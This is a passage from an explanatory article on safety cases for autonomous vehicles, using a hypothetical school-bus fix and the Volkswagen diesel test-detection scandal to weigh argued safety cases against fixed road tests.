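The gap between the two systems may narrow. At a UN meeting in January 2026, the US representative said her country intended to publish the draft global regulation for public comment. The regulation will not bind US manufacturers unless the government writes it into national law. A paper NHTSA submitted to a UN working group in October lists safety cases, remote assistance, work zones and validation among its potential topics, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

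### A safety case for the school bus fix

Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have used safety cases for decades. For autonomous vehicles, the best-known standard is UL 4600, which the American standards organization UL first published in 2020. The maker states a claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, and an independent assessor reviews the result. The standard sets no minimum mileage or pass mark.

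Suppose a maker wants to claim, before releasing a fix, that its cars will illegally pass fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses on ordinary school days in Austin. Its argument might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The checking program catches every illegal pass | People review a sample of runs on video | A car rolls past at 5 mph and the program doesn't count it |
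| The fixed version rarely fails in simulation | 10,000 simulated encounters without a recurrence | The runs are near copies of each other |
| The simulator reproduces the known failures | The unfixed version fails in the same encounters as on the road | It reproduces only a tenth of them |
| **Weakest link:** the simulated encounters include whatever makes a car leave early on a real street | Incident records, scene search and staged encounters with real buses | A cause that nobody thought to include, such as a wrong answer from a remote assistant |
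| The cars run the software that the maker tested | Version numbers in each car's log | A later update changes the predictions |

The fourth claim is the weakest because its evidence comes mostly from failures that engineers already know about or can imagine. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation is also less suited to showing that a system can withstand unknown triggers, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary.

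The argument holds only if all five claims are true. If an assessor is 60% sure of the fourth claim and 95% sure of each of the other four, the chance that all five are true is at most 60%. It could be as low as 40% (100 − 40 − 4 × 5) if no two claims would be false together. Another million simulated encounters would strengthen only the second claim, so they could not raise the chance above 60%. Encounters on real streets would help much more, because they include causes that nobody has listed.

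### Can a maker argue its way to any conclusion?

The main criticism of safety cases is that the people who write them know the conclusion before they start. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people who have to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather they looked for ways it could be unsafe.

In 2006, a Nimrod, a British military patrol plane, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared its safety case had largely assumed the plane was safe because the type had flown for decades. They treated the work as paperwork and missed serious dangers in the design.

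The inquiry nevertheless recommended keeping safety cases, but making them shorter and focused on risks. Supporters have also developed methods in which authors must list everything that could defeat a claim and then try to rule it out, as in the last column of the table. UL 4600 adds indicators that the maker tracks after release. For the school bus fix, one indicator could be how often remote assistants wrongly tell a car that a bus has no active signals. If that happens more often than the maker assumed in its argument, the maker has to revise the argument.

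These measures depend on assessors who have the time and skill to find what is missing. Under the EU regulation, the authority assesses the maker's argument through spot checks, which are better at finding a flawed claim than a missing one. Even so, a safety case with a stated rate and named assumptions gives outsiders something to disprove, unlike a statement that validation was successful.

### The diesel precedent

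A fixed test with a pass mark leaves less room for argument, but a manufacturer can tailor its product to the test. For years, European and American regulators measured car exhaust in laboratories by running each car on rollers through a prescribed pattern of speeds. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove three diesel cars on ordinary roads and measured their exhaust with portable instruments. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The researchers published their report in May 2014.

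Volkswagen responded in December 2014 with a recall and new software. California's air regulator then tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road, and found that the fix had helped only a little. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software detected the laboratory test from signs such as speed, steering and running time, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

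European officials had begun work on a road test before the scandal. The test became binding for new car models in September 2017 and requires a 90- to 120-minute drive in ordinary traffic with instruments on board.

A driverless car's good result on a known, fixed test may not carry over to the road, whether engineers set out to cheat or only tuned the policy too often against the same scenes. Varying the test helps in both cases. Under the EU regulation, the authority chooses the combinations of speeds, positions and road shapes for its tests of automated cars.

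However, Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to deceive the regulator, and nothing in the public record suggests that Waymo did the same. Investigators who suspect deception need to search the code and the company's records for a mechanism that detects tests. If the maker made an honest mistake, its engineers can help look for the cause.

A road test is also much better at exposing excess emissions than a rare behavior. A dirty diesel emits too much on nearly every drive, so a single trip can reveal it. If a driverless car meets a stopped school bus once every 500 miles, only about one in ten two-hour tests at 25 mph would include one. If the car illegally passed 1 in 100 of those buses, an illegal pass would occur in about 1 in 1,000 tests.
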